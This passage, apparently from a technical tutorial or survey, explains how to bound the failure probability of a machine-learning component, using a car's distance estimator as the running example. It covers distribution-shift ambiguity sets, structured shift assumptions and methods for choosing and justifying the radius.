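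The cruder bound makes it easy to allow for sampling error because its first term is an ordinary probability. With a 0.35 m buffer, 100 of the 10,000 frames fail or lie in the buffer. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 100 frames is 1.18%, and adding 0.71% gives a bound of 1.89% with 95% confidence. The engineers must either fix the buffer width before they see the data or correct for trying several. If the bound for each of h widths holds with confidence 1 − β, all h bounds hold together with confidence at least 1 − hβ, and the engineers may report the lowest.

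Campi and colleagues bound the first term without separate test data, by counting the training points that fail, or that help determine the fitted model, when each point may move by up to w. In one example, they drew 500 random points from a disk of radius 1, enclosed them in the smallest convex shape, and counted a new point outside the shape as a failure. For a Wasserstein radius of 0.001, the best of 30 buffer widths gave a bound of 0.2088 with 99.9% confidence, with about 0.165 from the first term and 0.043 from the added term. They then constructed a bad distribution inside the ball by moving probability from just inside the shape's edge to just outside it, which gave a failure probability of 0.1178. The bound was therefore less than twice the worst failure probability that a shift within the ball could cause, even though it has to hold for any nominal distribution, not only a uniform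 one on a disk.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the result to moving systems. From 1,000 simulated trajectories, they learned regions meant to contain the system's state at each time step. A trajectory fails if it leaves its region at any step. Their bound on the failure probability again adds the Wasserstein radius divided by the buffer width. They tested it on 3,000 trajectories whose starting points and disturbances came from slightly shifted normal distributions, within a Wasserstein radius of 0.0243. For all three region shapes, the share of trajectories that failed was below the bound. This kind of test can reveal a wrong bound, but a single mild shift is a weak test of the worst case. Pantazis and Chong warn that the added term can become large for bigger shifts unless the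 engineer adjusts the buffer.

To keep the added term below 0.1%, the buffer must be 1,000 times as wide as the radius. For the estimator, this would be 2.5 m, which is more than the 2 m limit, so every frame would lie in the buffer.

### Knowing only the mean and covariance

For a mean-and-covariance set, Kuhn and colleagues give a formula due to Marshall and Olkin that applies when the failure set is convex. If the nearest failing value is k standard deviations from the mean, then

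b = 1 / (1 + k²)

Errors of 2 m or more form a convex set only if they are all in one direction. Suppose that only overestimating the distance by 2 m or more counts as a failure, and that the error has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 m. The 2 m limit is then k = 4 standard deviations from the mean, so b = 1/17, or 5.9%, whereas a normal distribution would give a failure probability of 0.003%. The worst distribution puts 1/17 of the probability at +2 m and the rest at −0.125 m. For b to be 1%, the limit would have to be about 10 standard deviations from the mean, and for 0.01%, about 100.

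### A stricter target for the nominal distribution

Engineers can also invert all of the reweighting formulas to find the largest nominal failure probability that still guarantees the original target for every distribution in the set. Heinlein and colleagues call this stricter target the perturbed risk level. Engineers can then test or design the component using ordinary methods that ignore shift, with the perturbed risk level as the target.

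To keep the worst-case failure probability within the estimator's 1% contract, the failure probability before the shift can be at most 1% − 0.5% = 0.5% for a total variation radius of 0.005, and at most 1% / 2 = 0.5% for a density ratio of 2. The estimator's 0.41% meets both limits. It exceeds the limits of 0.38% for a chi-squared radius of 0.01 and 0.16% for a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01. For a total variation radius of 0.01, the limit is zero.

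These radii are arbitrary, so we cannot use them to tell which measure is the least conservative. A fairer comparison uses the balls that Heinlein and colleagues fitted around the same 25 normal distributions. They calculated the perturbed risk level for these balls with a target of 0.01. The last column below gives the number of independent, failure-free test frames needed to establish each level with 95% confidence. Without shift, 299 frames would be enough.

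| Measure | Required nominal risk | Failure-free frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.0049 | about 610 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0003 | about 11,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0 after rounding | about 150 billion |
| Hellinger | 0 | no number is enough |
| Total variation | 0 | no number is enough |

The Kullback–Leibler level is not exactly zero. Their formula gives about 2 in 100 billion, which for testing purposes is the same thing.

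The balls cause the zeros, since the 25 distributions themselves are fairly harmless. Suppose a failure is any value whose distance from zero exceeds some limit. For the worst normal distribution the experiment could have drawn, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a limit of about 5.7 keeps the failure probability at 1%. Meeting the density-ratio requirement on its own nominal distribution also takes a limit of about 5.7, so the density ratio barely raises the limit in this case. But the total variation ball of radius 0.24 also contains distributions that put 24% of the probability on failures, however large the limit is, so no limit can keep the worst-case failure probability at 1%.

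### Rare failures

Safety requirements are often much stricter than 1%, and most of these sets then become useless. If the additive allowance exceeds the target, even a component with zero nominal risk can't be guaranteed to meet it. For a target of 0.01%, the total variation radius has to be below 0.0001, which means that fewer than one frame in 10,000 may change. The Kullback–Leibler set becomes useless even faster as the target tightens. At a radius of 0.01, the required nominal risk falls from 0.16% for a target of 1% to about 10⁻⁴⁸ for a target of 0.01%.

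Heinlein and colleagues show that, in general, as the target falls, the perturbed risk level falls faster than the target for all the measures except the density ratio, where the two stay in proportion. In their example, the density ratio allowed the highest nominal risk for every target below 0.4. When the perturbed risk level reaches zero, guaranteeing the target requires showing that the component works for every possible input, which sampling cannot do.

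A system designed to tolerate errors in single frames avoids some of this trouble. Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss a sign in 10% of images because the software combines 12 of them. A total variation radius of 0.05 would still leave a target of 5% per image. But the combined calculation assumes that misses in different images are independent, and a shift such as fog would affect all 12.

The density ratio keeps its advantage only if the bound holds everywhere, including far out in the tails, where there is little data. For normal distributions in one dimension, Heinlein and colleagues give the ratio in closed form. If the nominal distribution has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the deployment distribution has mean μ and a smaller standard deviation σ, then

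M = (σ₀ / σ) · exp( (μ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀² − σ²)) )

Suppose the estimator's nominal error has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 m, and that a bias of 0.1 m appears in deployment. If the deployment standard deviation is 0.45 m, M is 1.2. At 0.49 m it is 1.7, at 0.499 m it is about 150, and at 0.5 m it is infinite. No realistic test could distinguish the last three cases. A wider nominal distribution avoids the problem, but the engineers must then meet the stricter target on a distribution with a larger share of extreme errors, and frames from ordinary driving are no longer enough to test that.

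## Using knowledge of the kind of shift to shrink the set

An engineer often knows what kind of change to expect, even without knowing its exact size. A car sold in a wetter region will be driven in rain more often, but each rainy street may look much as it did in the test. A ball around the test distribution does not use this knowledge, since it includes every kind of change up to a given size. The ambiguity set becomes much smaller if the engineer specifies which part of the distribution can change and assumes that the rest stays fixed.

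The table gives four assumptions of this kind. Here x is the input (a camera image), y is the correct answer (the true distance), and P(y | x) is the probability of y given x.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example for the distance estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y \| x), the correct answers for a given input | More images of tunnels |
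| Label shift | P(y), how often each answer occurs | P(x \| y), the inputs for a given answer | Cars ahead are more often far away, but a car at 80 m looks the same |
| Mixture shift | The shares of known conditions | The distribution within each condition | More rain |
| Parametric shift | One or more named causes, through a few numbers | How everything else depends on its causes | Lenses get dirty more often in rain |

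### The worst mixture of known conditions

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, write a mixture as Q = Σ q_d · P_d, where q_d is the share of condition d and P_d is the distribution within it. If r_d is the failure rate in condition d, the overall failure rate is Σ q_d · r_d. When each share has an upper limit, the worst case can be found by assigning the largest permitted share to the condition with the highest failure rate, then to the next highest, and so on until the shares add up to 100%.

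Suppose that rain can make up at most 20% of the estimator's frames and night at most 40%, limits that would come from a specification of where and when the car may drive. The worst mixture then has 20% rain, 40% night and 40% day:

b = 0.20 × 3.20% + 0.40 × 0.40% + 0.40 × 0.10% = 0.84%

The estimator meets its 1% contract. A total variation ball would need a radius of 0.4 to contain this mixture, because 40% of all frames have moved out of the day condition. The worst-case failure probability over that ball is about 40%, since the ball includes distributions in which all those frames are failures.

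Most of the improvement comes from holding the failure rate within each condition constant. If the same ball could change only the shares of day, night and rain, the worst case would be a shift of 40% of frames from day to rain, which gives a failure rate of 1.54%. The separate limits on rain and night then reduce this to 0.84%.

These figures use the measured failure rates without allowing for sampling error. The next table replaces each rate with its 95% upper limit.

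| Condition | Test frames | Share in worst mixture | Measured rate | 95% upper limit | Contribution at upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 40% | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Night | 1,500 | 40% | 0.40% | 0.79% | 0.32% |
| Rain | 500 | 20% | 3.20% | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 0.84% | | 1.35% |

The worst case is now about 1.4%, so the engineers can't claim that the estimator meets its contract. The three limits are also guaranteed to hold together with only 85% confidence. Computing each limit at 98.3% confidence restores the joint confidence to 95% and raises the worst case to about 1.5%.

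The main shortage is rain data. Rain makes up only a fifth of the worst mixture but accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.51 percentage points added by the upper limits. Even unlimited rain data would leave the total at 1.03%, because the night limit is also loose. With 20,000 rainy frames, 6,000 night frames and the same measured rates, the total from the individual 95% limits would be 0.98%.

### Covariate shift and label shift

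The calculation is the same for label shift, except that frames are grouped by the correct answer. The engineers measure a failure rate for each range of distances and assume a limit on how common each range can become.

Under covariate shift, the worst case is the highest average of r(x), the failure probability for input x, over the permitted distributions of inputs. The covariate-shift assumption helps only if whether the estimator fails is uncertain given x. If x is a clear image, it almost determines the true distance, and the network is deterministic, so r(x) is close to 0 or 1. The worst distribution can then put more weight on the failing images, and an f-divergence ball over images gives almost the same bound as one over images and distances together. If x is only a label such as "rain", r(x) averages over many frames and the bound is much lower. But the assumption is then much stronger,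 because the failure rate in rain must stay the same after the shift.

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) shows how much the covariate-shift assumption can save when the outcome is noisy. In its example, a decision-maker sees a signal z, chooses a number a between −1 and 1, and pays c · a. The cost c equals z plus noise, where z and the noise are both normal with mean zero. The decision-maker wants to keep a high percentile of the payment low. If z makes the sign of c clear enough, the best choice is −1 or 1. Otherwise it is 0, which rules out both a loss and a gain.

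Now suppose the mean of the signal rises by s. Under covariate shift, the distribution of c given z stays the same, so the old decision rule remains valid for any s. A ball that contains the shifted distribution also contains distributions in which c and z have moved in opposite directions, which would make the signal misleading. The table shows how often the decision-maker chooses the safe option when both variances are 1 and the 80th percentile is used.

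| Shift s | Assuming covariate shift | Worst-case ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | 99.8% |

The published formula for the ball gives 90% and 95% for the two shifts. The formula understates how far the average cost can drift within the ball at a given signal, and the table corrects for this.

Engineers can estimate the shift directly from unlabelled inputs collected at the deployment site by training a classifier to tell them from test inputs. If the two samples are equally large, each input's weight is p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input came from deployment. Cai and colleagues used such weights to calibrate prediction sets with a target coverage of 80%, an approach related to weighted conformal prediction. In a simulation with four input variables, each shifted by one standard deviation, coverage was 55% without the weights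 and 81% with them.

### Shifts in named causes

A change in one cause can affect many variables at once. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, introduced a way to describe such changes with a few parameters. They write the joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions, choose the ones that may shift, and hold the others fixed. For a yes/no variable, the simplest shift adds a number δ to its log-odds:

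ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + δ

where p is the old probability and q the new one. Raising the share of rain from 5% to 20% corresponds to δ = 1.56. The analyst can also use a different δ for each subgroup.

The main example is a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. A hospital may change its testing policy without any change in the disease. If δ has no limit, the worst policy tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would do that, so the analyst has to limit δ separately for sick and healthy patients.

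Every shifted distribution is a reweighting of the test data, so the loss for any single δ is a weighted average. Searching for the worst δ is harder, because the loss can have many local peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate it near δ = 0:

expected loss ≈ nominal loss + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

Covariances between the loss and the shifting variables in the test data give estimates of the vector g and the matrix H. An algorithm can then efficiently find the largest value of the resulting quadratic over all δ up to a given length.

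They tested the method on a network that classifies gender in synthetic face images. The shifts had 31 parameters and changed how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred in each group. With a length limit of 2, the method found shifts that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A direct search over reweighted data took about 200 times as long and found shifts that reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. With a length limit of 8, the quadratic method found shifts that reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points on average.

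The quadratic approximation alone cannot provide a guarantee, because it can underestimate the loss. In the face experiment it was slightly pessimistic, predicting 86.3% accuracy when the true figure was 87.4%, but it is not guaranteed to err in this direction. Thams and colleagues also bound the approximation error for a shift in a single variable, and an engineer would have to add this bound to the estimated loss. Without the bound, the method is better suited to finding weaknesses than to certifying a maximum failure rate.

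### Distances that depend on direction

An engineer can also build knowledge of the shift into a Wasserstein ball by choosing how to measure the distance between inputs. Suppose a sensor has two readings and the second hardly drifts. The engineer can measure a move from z to z′ by ‖Λ(z′ − z)‖, where Λ is a positive definite matrix. If Λ = diag(1, 5), a W₁ radius of 0.2 allows an average drift of up to 0.2 in the first reading but only 0.04 in the second.

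In *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) choose Λ automatically by simulating a controller from many starting states and adjusting Λ to reduce its average cost while limiting constraint violations. In their main experiment, they built the set from 10 sampled disturbance sequences for a system with two state variables. The learned distance reduced the average cost from 862.8 to 46.24 and the share of runs with constraint violations from 8% to 7.8%. In an inventory problem, the average cost fell from 808.48 to 397.90.

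However, this saving comes from the learned distance leading to a controller that does better on typical disturbances, not from a smaller set. To preserve the statistical guarantee, Wu and colleagues multiply the radius by the largest eigenvalue of Λ. In the sensor example, the radius grows from 0.2 to 1, which allows an average drift of 1 in the first reading and 0.2 in the second. The new set contains the whole ordinary ball, so no controller can have a lower worst-case cost over the new set than over the ball. The disturbances in the experiments came from the same distribution as the samples, so the results do not test performance under shift. An engineer who wants a smaller set has to keep the radius at 0.2 and show from other evidence that the second reading drifts as little as that set allows.

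### Which structures real shifts follow

Researchers have tested these assumptions mainly on tabular data, such as census records. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and found 169 training-test pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. To split each drop into parts, they used the method of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which reweights both datasets to the same mix of shared inputs. Any remaining difference in error must come from a change in P(y | x).

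In 87% of the pairs, changes in the relation between inputs and outcome caused more than half of the drop in accuracy, so assuming only covariate shift would have been wrong for most of them. For example, a model that predicted income from census data was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for English ability reduced the drop from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. The relation between the recorded variables and income had changed largely because the original data left out English ability.

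The same problem occurs in medicine, where patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes at different hospitals. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists differences in care and unrecorded genetic changes as reasons.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) explains why several kinds of shift often occur together. If a hidden factor influences both x and y, a change in that factor can alter P(x), P(y), P(x | y) and P(y | x) at once. The paper reports all four changes in eight real datasets. But in seven of them, the estimated change in P(y | x) exceeds the largest value possible for a yes/no outcome, so the evidence for that change is weak.

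Gardner and colleagues also say that real shifts almost always mix several kinds. Across 15 tasks, a model's original accuracy and the change in P(y) together explained 99% of the variation in its accuracy after the shift, which seems to favour label shift. However, P(y) can also change because P(x) or P(y | x) has changed, and methods designed for label shift did not remove the drop in accuracy.

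For images, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that covariate shift is usual because people label the same image consistently. Covariate shift is plausible for the distance estimator too, unless the manufacturer fits a lens with a different focal length, which would make the same image correspond to a different distance. But the 0.84% bound also requires the failure rate in rain to stay the same, and heavier rain could raise that rate without changing the correct distance for any image.

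### When the structural assumption is wrong

A wrong structural assumption can make the bound false, whereas an unnecessarily large ball only makes it loose. Suppose the new region has heavier rain and the failure rate in rain is 6% instead of 3.2%. The worst mixture then fails in 1.40% of frames, even though rain and night stay within their limits. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case loss from their own method may be too optimistic if the specified shifts leave out important real changes. A generic ball with too small a radius has the same weakness. The total variation ball of radius 0.4 would have covered the heavier rain, but its 40% bound is useless.

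One remedy is to test the fixed part on data from new sites, which requires correct answers as well as inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that tests for covariate shift assume that P(y | x) has not changed. For the estimator, the engineers would have to drive in the new region with an accurate distance sensor, such as a laser scanner.

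With the measured rates for day and night, the contract holds in the worst mixture if the failure rate in rain is at most 4.0%. A safe way to check this at the new site is to require the upper confidence limit on that rate to be below 4.0%. With 64 failures in 2,000 independent rainy frames, the 95% upper limit would be 3.9%. Finding no significant difference between sites is not enough, because with 500 rainy frames from each site, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a rise from 3.2% to 4.5% about 70% of the time.

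An average can also hide a change in a small group. In one simulation in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), the relation between inputs and outcomes changed for 7.8% of the data, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.5%. The paper's method therefore tests subgroups separately. Conditions that occur at only one site cannot be compared this way. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains that the usual measure of change in P(y | x) is not well defined where the two datasets do not overlap.

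Another remedy is to put a small total variation ball around every permitted mixture. At the measured rates, the estimator's worst mixture has a failure rate of 0.84%, which leaves room for a radius of 0.16%. That is just enough to cover a rise in the failure rate in rain from 3.2% to 4.0% when rain makes up 20% of frames. A rise to 6% would need a radius of 0.56%. Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for their reweighted prediction sets, whose coverage error grows by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and the true deployment distribution. With the upper limits in place of the measured rates, the worst mixture is already at 1.35%, so the engineers need more rain and night data before they can add a ball of any size.

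## Choosing and justifying the radius

The radii in the examples so far were arbitrary. A real guarantee needs evidence that the deployment distribution lies within the radius. For a Wasserstein ball centred on test data, the radius has to cover both sampling error and shift.

Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each of the N test frames a probability of 1/N. Let P be the distribution that the frames came from, and Q the deployment distribution. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

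W₁(P̂, Q) ≤ W₁(P̂, P) + W₁(P, Q)

If the distance from P̂ to P is at most r_sample and the distance from P to Q is at most r_shift, then a radius of r_sample + r_shift around P̂ covers Q. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the combined radius covers Q with at least 90% confidence.

Each further approximation adds a term to the radius. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, merge similar samples to save computing time and add the distance between the original and merged samples to the radius. Without such a term, the ball can contain the true distribution less often than intended, as Guo (2026) shows in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. In simulated inventory problems, Guo fitted a model to the data and replaced the model with random scenarios drawn from it. With as many scenarios as data points,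 a ball meant to contain the true distribution 95% of the time did so 87.5% of the time. Using ten times as many scenarios raised this to 94.2%.

Splitting the radius between sampling error and shift does not work for every measure. Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences do not obey the triangle inequality. Total variation does, but the distance between a continuous P and any finite sample is always 1, the maximum. With these measures, the upper limit on the failure probability can account for sampling error instead, which leaves the whole radius for shift.

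### Sampling error and dimension

Concentration theorems limit how far a sample is likely to lie from its source. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, use one by Fournier and Guillin. It applies to independent samples with d dimensions if extreme values are rare enough. For d other than 2 and ε up to 1,

Pr[ W₁(P̂, P) ≥ ε ] ≤ c₁ · exp(−c₂ · N · ε^max(d, 2))

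Setting the right-hand side to a permitted error probability β and solving for ε gives the sampling radius for large N:

r_sample = ( ln(c₁ / β) / (c₂ · N) )^(1 / max(d, 2))

In more than two dimensions, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions. For greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 1,024 dimensions, a million times as much data would shrink the radius by only 1.3%. Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

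The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how rare extreme values are. Boso, Boskos and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics of Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws with Uncertain Inputs*, find them cumbersome to work out, but point out that the ratio between the radii at two sample sizes is explicit. For bounded data, their radius is also proportional to the width of the range of possible values. Gracia and colleagues give a version that engineers can compute, which adds a bound on the expected distance to an allowance for bad luck:

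φ · √( ln(1 / β) / (2N) )

Here φ is the largest possible distance between two values.

Even in one dimension, the resulting radius can be too large to use. Suppose the estimator's errors always lie between −5 m and +5 m, so φ is 10 m. With 10,000 frames, the expected distance is at most φ / (2√N), or 5 cm, and the allowance for an unlucky sample is 12 cm at 95% confidence. The sampling radius is therefore 17 cm, but the estimator's contract holds only for radii below about 1.2 mm. Reducing the sampling radius to 1.2 mm would take about 200 million frames, and none of the permitted radius would be left to cover distribution shift.

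### Smaller radii for a single loss

The sampling radius is so large because it covers every Lipschitz loss at once. W₁ is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of the same function, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. But a contract usually concerns one fixed loss, and if that loss has finite variance, its sample average approaches its true average at the rate N^(−1/2) in any dimension.

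Kuhn and colleagues review results in which the ball need not contain P. It only needs to contain some distribution whose loss is at least as high as the loss under P. For linear prediction models, for example, only a one-dimensional projection of the data affects the loss, and a radius proportional to N^(−1/2) is enough.

Guo defines the distributional radius as the radius a ball needs to contain the true distribution P, and the certificate radius as the radius it needs to give a valid bound. The certificate radius is never larger than the distributional radius. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, balls with bootstrapped radii never contained P, but the worst-case cost over the ball was always at least as high as the true cost. Guo checked containment with an approximate distance, which was off by 25% on average in ten cases where the exact distance was known.

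For the estimator, the buffer argument removes the need for the sampling radius, which was an unusable 17 cm for the same 10,000 frames. Suppose the engineers choose a buffer of 0.15 m before the test. If the margins are evenly spread, 60 of the 10,000 frames fail or lie in the buffer, and the 95% upper limit on their share is 0.74%. This leaves 0.26 percentage points for frames that move further than 0.15 m, which allows an average shift of 0.38 mm. The test therefore supports the contract with 95% confidence for any average shift up to 0.38 mm.

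However, the result covers only one loss, so the engineers have to repeat the calculation if they retrain the network or change the 2 m limit.

### Why test data cannot supply the shift radius

A radius that shrinks to zero as the test grows can protect against overfitting, but not against a shift of fixed size. This is the starting point of Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, a theoretical study from August 2026. It bounds the excess loss in deployment, which is the loss of the trained decision minus the lowest loss that any decision could achieve there. With high probability over the training data,

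excess loss ≤ L · (distance from Q to the ball around P) + Λ(r) + (J_P − J_Q) + sampling error

L is the loss's Lipschitz constant. Λ(r) is how much the worst-case distribution in a ball of radius r adds to the loss of the best decision for P. J_P and J_Q are the lowest achievable losses under P and Q. A larger radius reduces the distance term, which reaches zero once the ball contains Q, but increases Λ(r). The sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/2), rather than at the concentration theorem's N^(−1/d) rate.

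The bound describes a trade-off but doesn't prove that a larger radius helps. In the paper's example, all the training data equal 1 and all the deployment data equal a. For radii r below 1, the two terms that depend on the radius add up to the larger of |a − 1| and r. The bound is therefore never lower than the one for ordinary training, and the robust method makes the same decision as ordinary training.

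Li and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to set the radius from training data alone. If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, they favour a ball of that size. If the direction is known but the size may be badly underestimated, robust satisficing can do better. Instead of choosing a radius, the engineer sets an acceptable loss, and the method minimises the rate at which the expected loss can exceed that level as the distribution moves away from the training data.

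Many researchers simply tune the radius. Gracia and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, all earlier sampling-based motion planners with Wasserstein sets tune it, probably because a guaranteed radius takes too much data and computation. Their own planner computes a guaranteed radius, but it accounts only for sampling error and for changes over time within the model. They assume that disturbances during deployment come from the same distribution as those in the data.

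### Ways to choose the shift radius

| Method | What the engineers do | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Ask experts for the largest plausible change | A stated assumption, with no probability attached |
| Cross-validation | Keep the radius that performs best on held-out data | Good average performance on similar data |
| Bootstrapping | Keep the smallest radius whose bound holds on enough resamples | An approximate allowance for sampling error |
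| Past shifts | Measure how far earlier sites or seasons lay from the test data | A probability, if the past and next shifts are exchangeable |
| Physical limits | Derive the largest change from a specification | A firm limit while the equipment meets its specification |

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tried cross-validation and bootstrapping on simulated portfolios of ten assets. For cross-validation, they split the data into five parts and held out each in turn. They optimised the portfolio on the other four parts with many radii, picked the radius that did best on the held-out part, and averaged the five choices. For bootstrapping, they drew 50 resamples with replacement, each of which leaves out about a third of the data. They kept the smallest radius for which the worst-case cost exceeded the cost on the left-out data in the required share of resamples. The bootstrapped bounds held more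 often than their targets of 75% and 90%. The radii from both methods shrank at about N^(−1/2), much faster than the N^(−1/10) rate in the concentration theorem.

Neither method measures shift if the held-out data come from the same source as the rest. With a very large test set, both would choose a radius near zero, even if conditions change next winter. Holding out whole sites or seasons instead of random frames would make the choice reflect at least some shift. Cross-validation also cannot distinguish between radii that lead to the same decision. In Guo's inventory problem, all seven candidate radii did so because the radius adds the same penalty to every decision. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* calibrates its transport budgets on distributions sampled from an assumed class, which helps only if that class resembles the true distribution.

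Physical limits can cover changes that have not yet been observed. If a specification guarantees that ageing changes each distance estimate by at most 0.3 mm, then 0.3 mm is a valid radius for both W∞ and W₁. A limit on the share of affected frames is much weaker. If 0.1% of frames may change and an error can move by up to 10 m, the W₁ radius is 1 cm, about eight times the maximum in the estimator's contract.

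Experts can judge a concrete distribution more easily than a number such as a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01, so it helps to show them the worst distribution in the set. For a model that diagnoses disease, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) finds a worst-case age distribution that differs substantially from the observed one. A doctor can say whether any hospital might have patients with that age distribution.

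### Bounds from past shifts

Suppose the manufacturer has measured how far the input distribution at each of 19 earlier sites was from the test distribution. If those 19 shifts and the shift at the next site are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, the next shift has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones, so the largest past shift is a valid radius with probability at least 95%.

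Guo proves the general rule. With T past shifts and a permitted error probability β, sort the shifts from smallest to largest and take number k:

k = ⌈(T + 1)(1 − β)⌉

For T = 19 and β = 5%, k is 19. With fewer than 19 past shifts, k exceeds T and the rule gives an infinite radius. For β = 1%, a finite radius requires at least 99 past shifts. If the engineers have only an upper limit on each past distance, they can use the limits instead, but the guaranteed probability then falls by the chance that the limit for the next site is too low.

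The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 19 past sites. An unlucky set may contain only mild shifts, and there is a 13.5% chance that the next site's shift has more than a 10% risk of exceeding the largest of the 19. To be 95% confident that this risk is at most 5%, the manufacturer needs 59 independent past shifts. The 95% also applies to only one new site. If the manufacturer expands to ten sites, the chance that all ten stay within the largest of 19 past shifts is 19/29, or about 66%.

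Exchangeability is believable if the manufacturer picks all 20 sites at random from one list. It becomes doubtful when the manufacturer started in easy cities and is moving to harder ones, or when the climate or traffic is changing steadily. Comparing all 190 pairs of sites does not create more evidence, because the pairs share the same 20 sources.

In Guo's simulations, the fixed rule failed when the data were not exchangeable. Over 1,500 time steps that included an abrupt change, balls with a radius set by this rule contained the true distribution only 59% of the time, as measured by the approximate distance. A method that kept adjusting the radius reached 95% but took 123 steps to recover after the change. This method also requires finding out afterwards whether each ball was large enough, which is difficult for a car on the road.

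If the engineers know the correct distances at all 19 sites, they can apply the same argument directly to the failure rates without using the ball. A radius for the inputs is more useful when the network changes, because the distances between sites still apply but the old failure rates do not.

### The largest tolerable radius

The engineers can also calculate the largest radius at which the contract still holds. For total variation, the estimator's contract allows a failure probability of 1% and its upper limit is 0.41%, so the largest tolerable radius is 0.59 percentage points. If the true failure probability is 0.30%, more test frames can raise this radius to at most 0.70 points.

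| Measure | Largest tolerable radius | Claim that the engineers must defend |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.59 percentage points | No event's probability changes by more than 0.59 points |
| Density ratio | 2.4 | No kind of input becomes more than 2.4 times as common |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.003 | For a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the mean drifts by at most 3.9 cm |
| W₁ on errors, 0.15 m buffer | 0.38 mm | Errors move by at most 0.38 mm per frame on average |

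A reviewer can now compare each claim with past shifts. The total-variation claim would quickly fail a check against weather records, because it does not allow rain to increase even from 5% to 6% of frames. The density-ratio claim allows rain to increase to about 12% of frames but allows no snow.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest change in the environment that pushes its performance past a permitted threshold. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as more intuitive than worst-case losses because the user specifies an acceptable loss instead of a plausible shift. However, Namkoong and colleagues prove that stability becomes harder to estimate as the permitted deterioration grows.

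Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the idea to statistical findings. They look for the smallest Kullback–Leibler shift that would reduce an estimated effect to zero, and report

s = exp(−D), where D is the size of that shift

A value near 1 means a tiny shift could overturn the finding. Analysts can also restrict the shift to specific variables to find out which ones the result depends on.

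A single tolerable radius cannot show which of two components is safer, because the answer depends on how the data change. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) lets data points both move and change weight, with an adjustable penalty for each. In one comparison, a network trained on deliberately disturbed inputs was more stable when the penalty for moving points was low, while a network trained to emphasise its worst losses was more stable when the penalty for changing their weights was low.

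The largest tolerable radius is a property of the component and its contract, so it is not evidence of how large the shift will be. An engineer who calculates a tolerable radius of 0.59 points cannot use that result to justify assuming that the shift will be at most 0.59 points.

### Signs of a badly chosen radius

- The radius has no unit, or the engineers copied it from a paper that measured distance differently.
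- It shrinks towards zero as the test set grows, so it covers only sampling error.
- It equals the largest tolerable radius, and nobody has separate evidence about the shift.
- A shift that the engineers have already measured, such as last winter's, exceeds it.
- Two random halves of the test set lie more than twice the claimed sampling radius for a half apart. By the triangle inequality, at least one half then lies outside that radius from P.
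- The worst distribution in the set is physically impossible, which means that the ball is too large or has the wrong shape.
- The decision no longer depends on the data. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio problem, a large enough radius leads to equal investments in all ten assets, whatever their past returns.

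## Measuring the shift between sensor datasets

To set a radius from past shifts, the engineers need a measured distance between the test data and the data from each earlier site. The data may be camera frames or lidar scans, which record the distances to surrounding surfaces with a laser. Either way, the measurement takes five steps:

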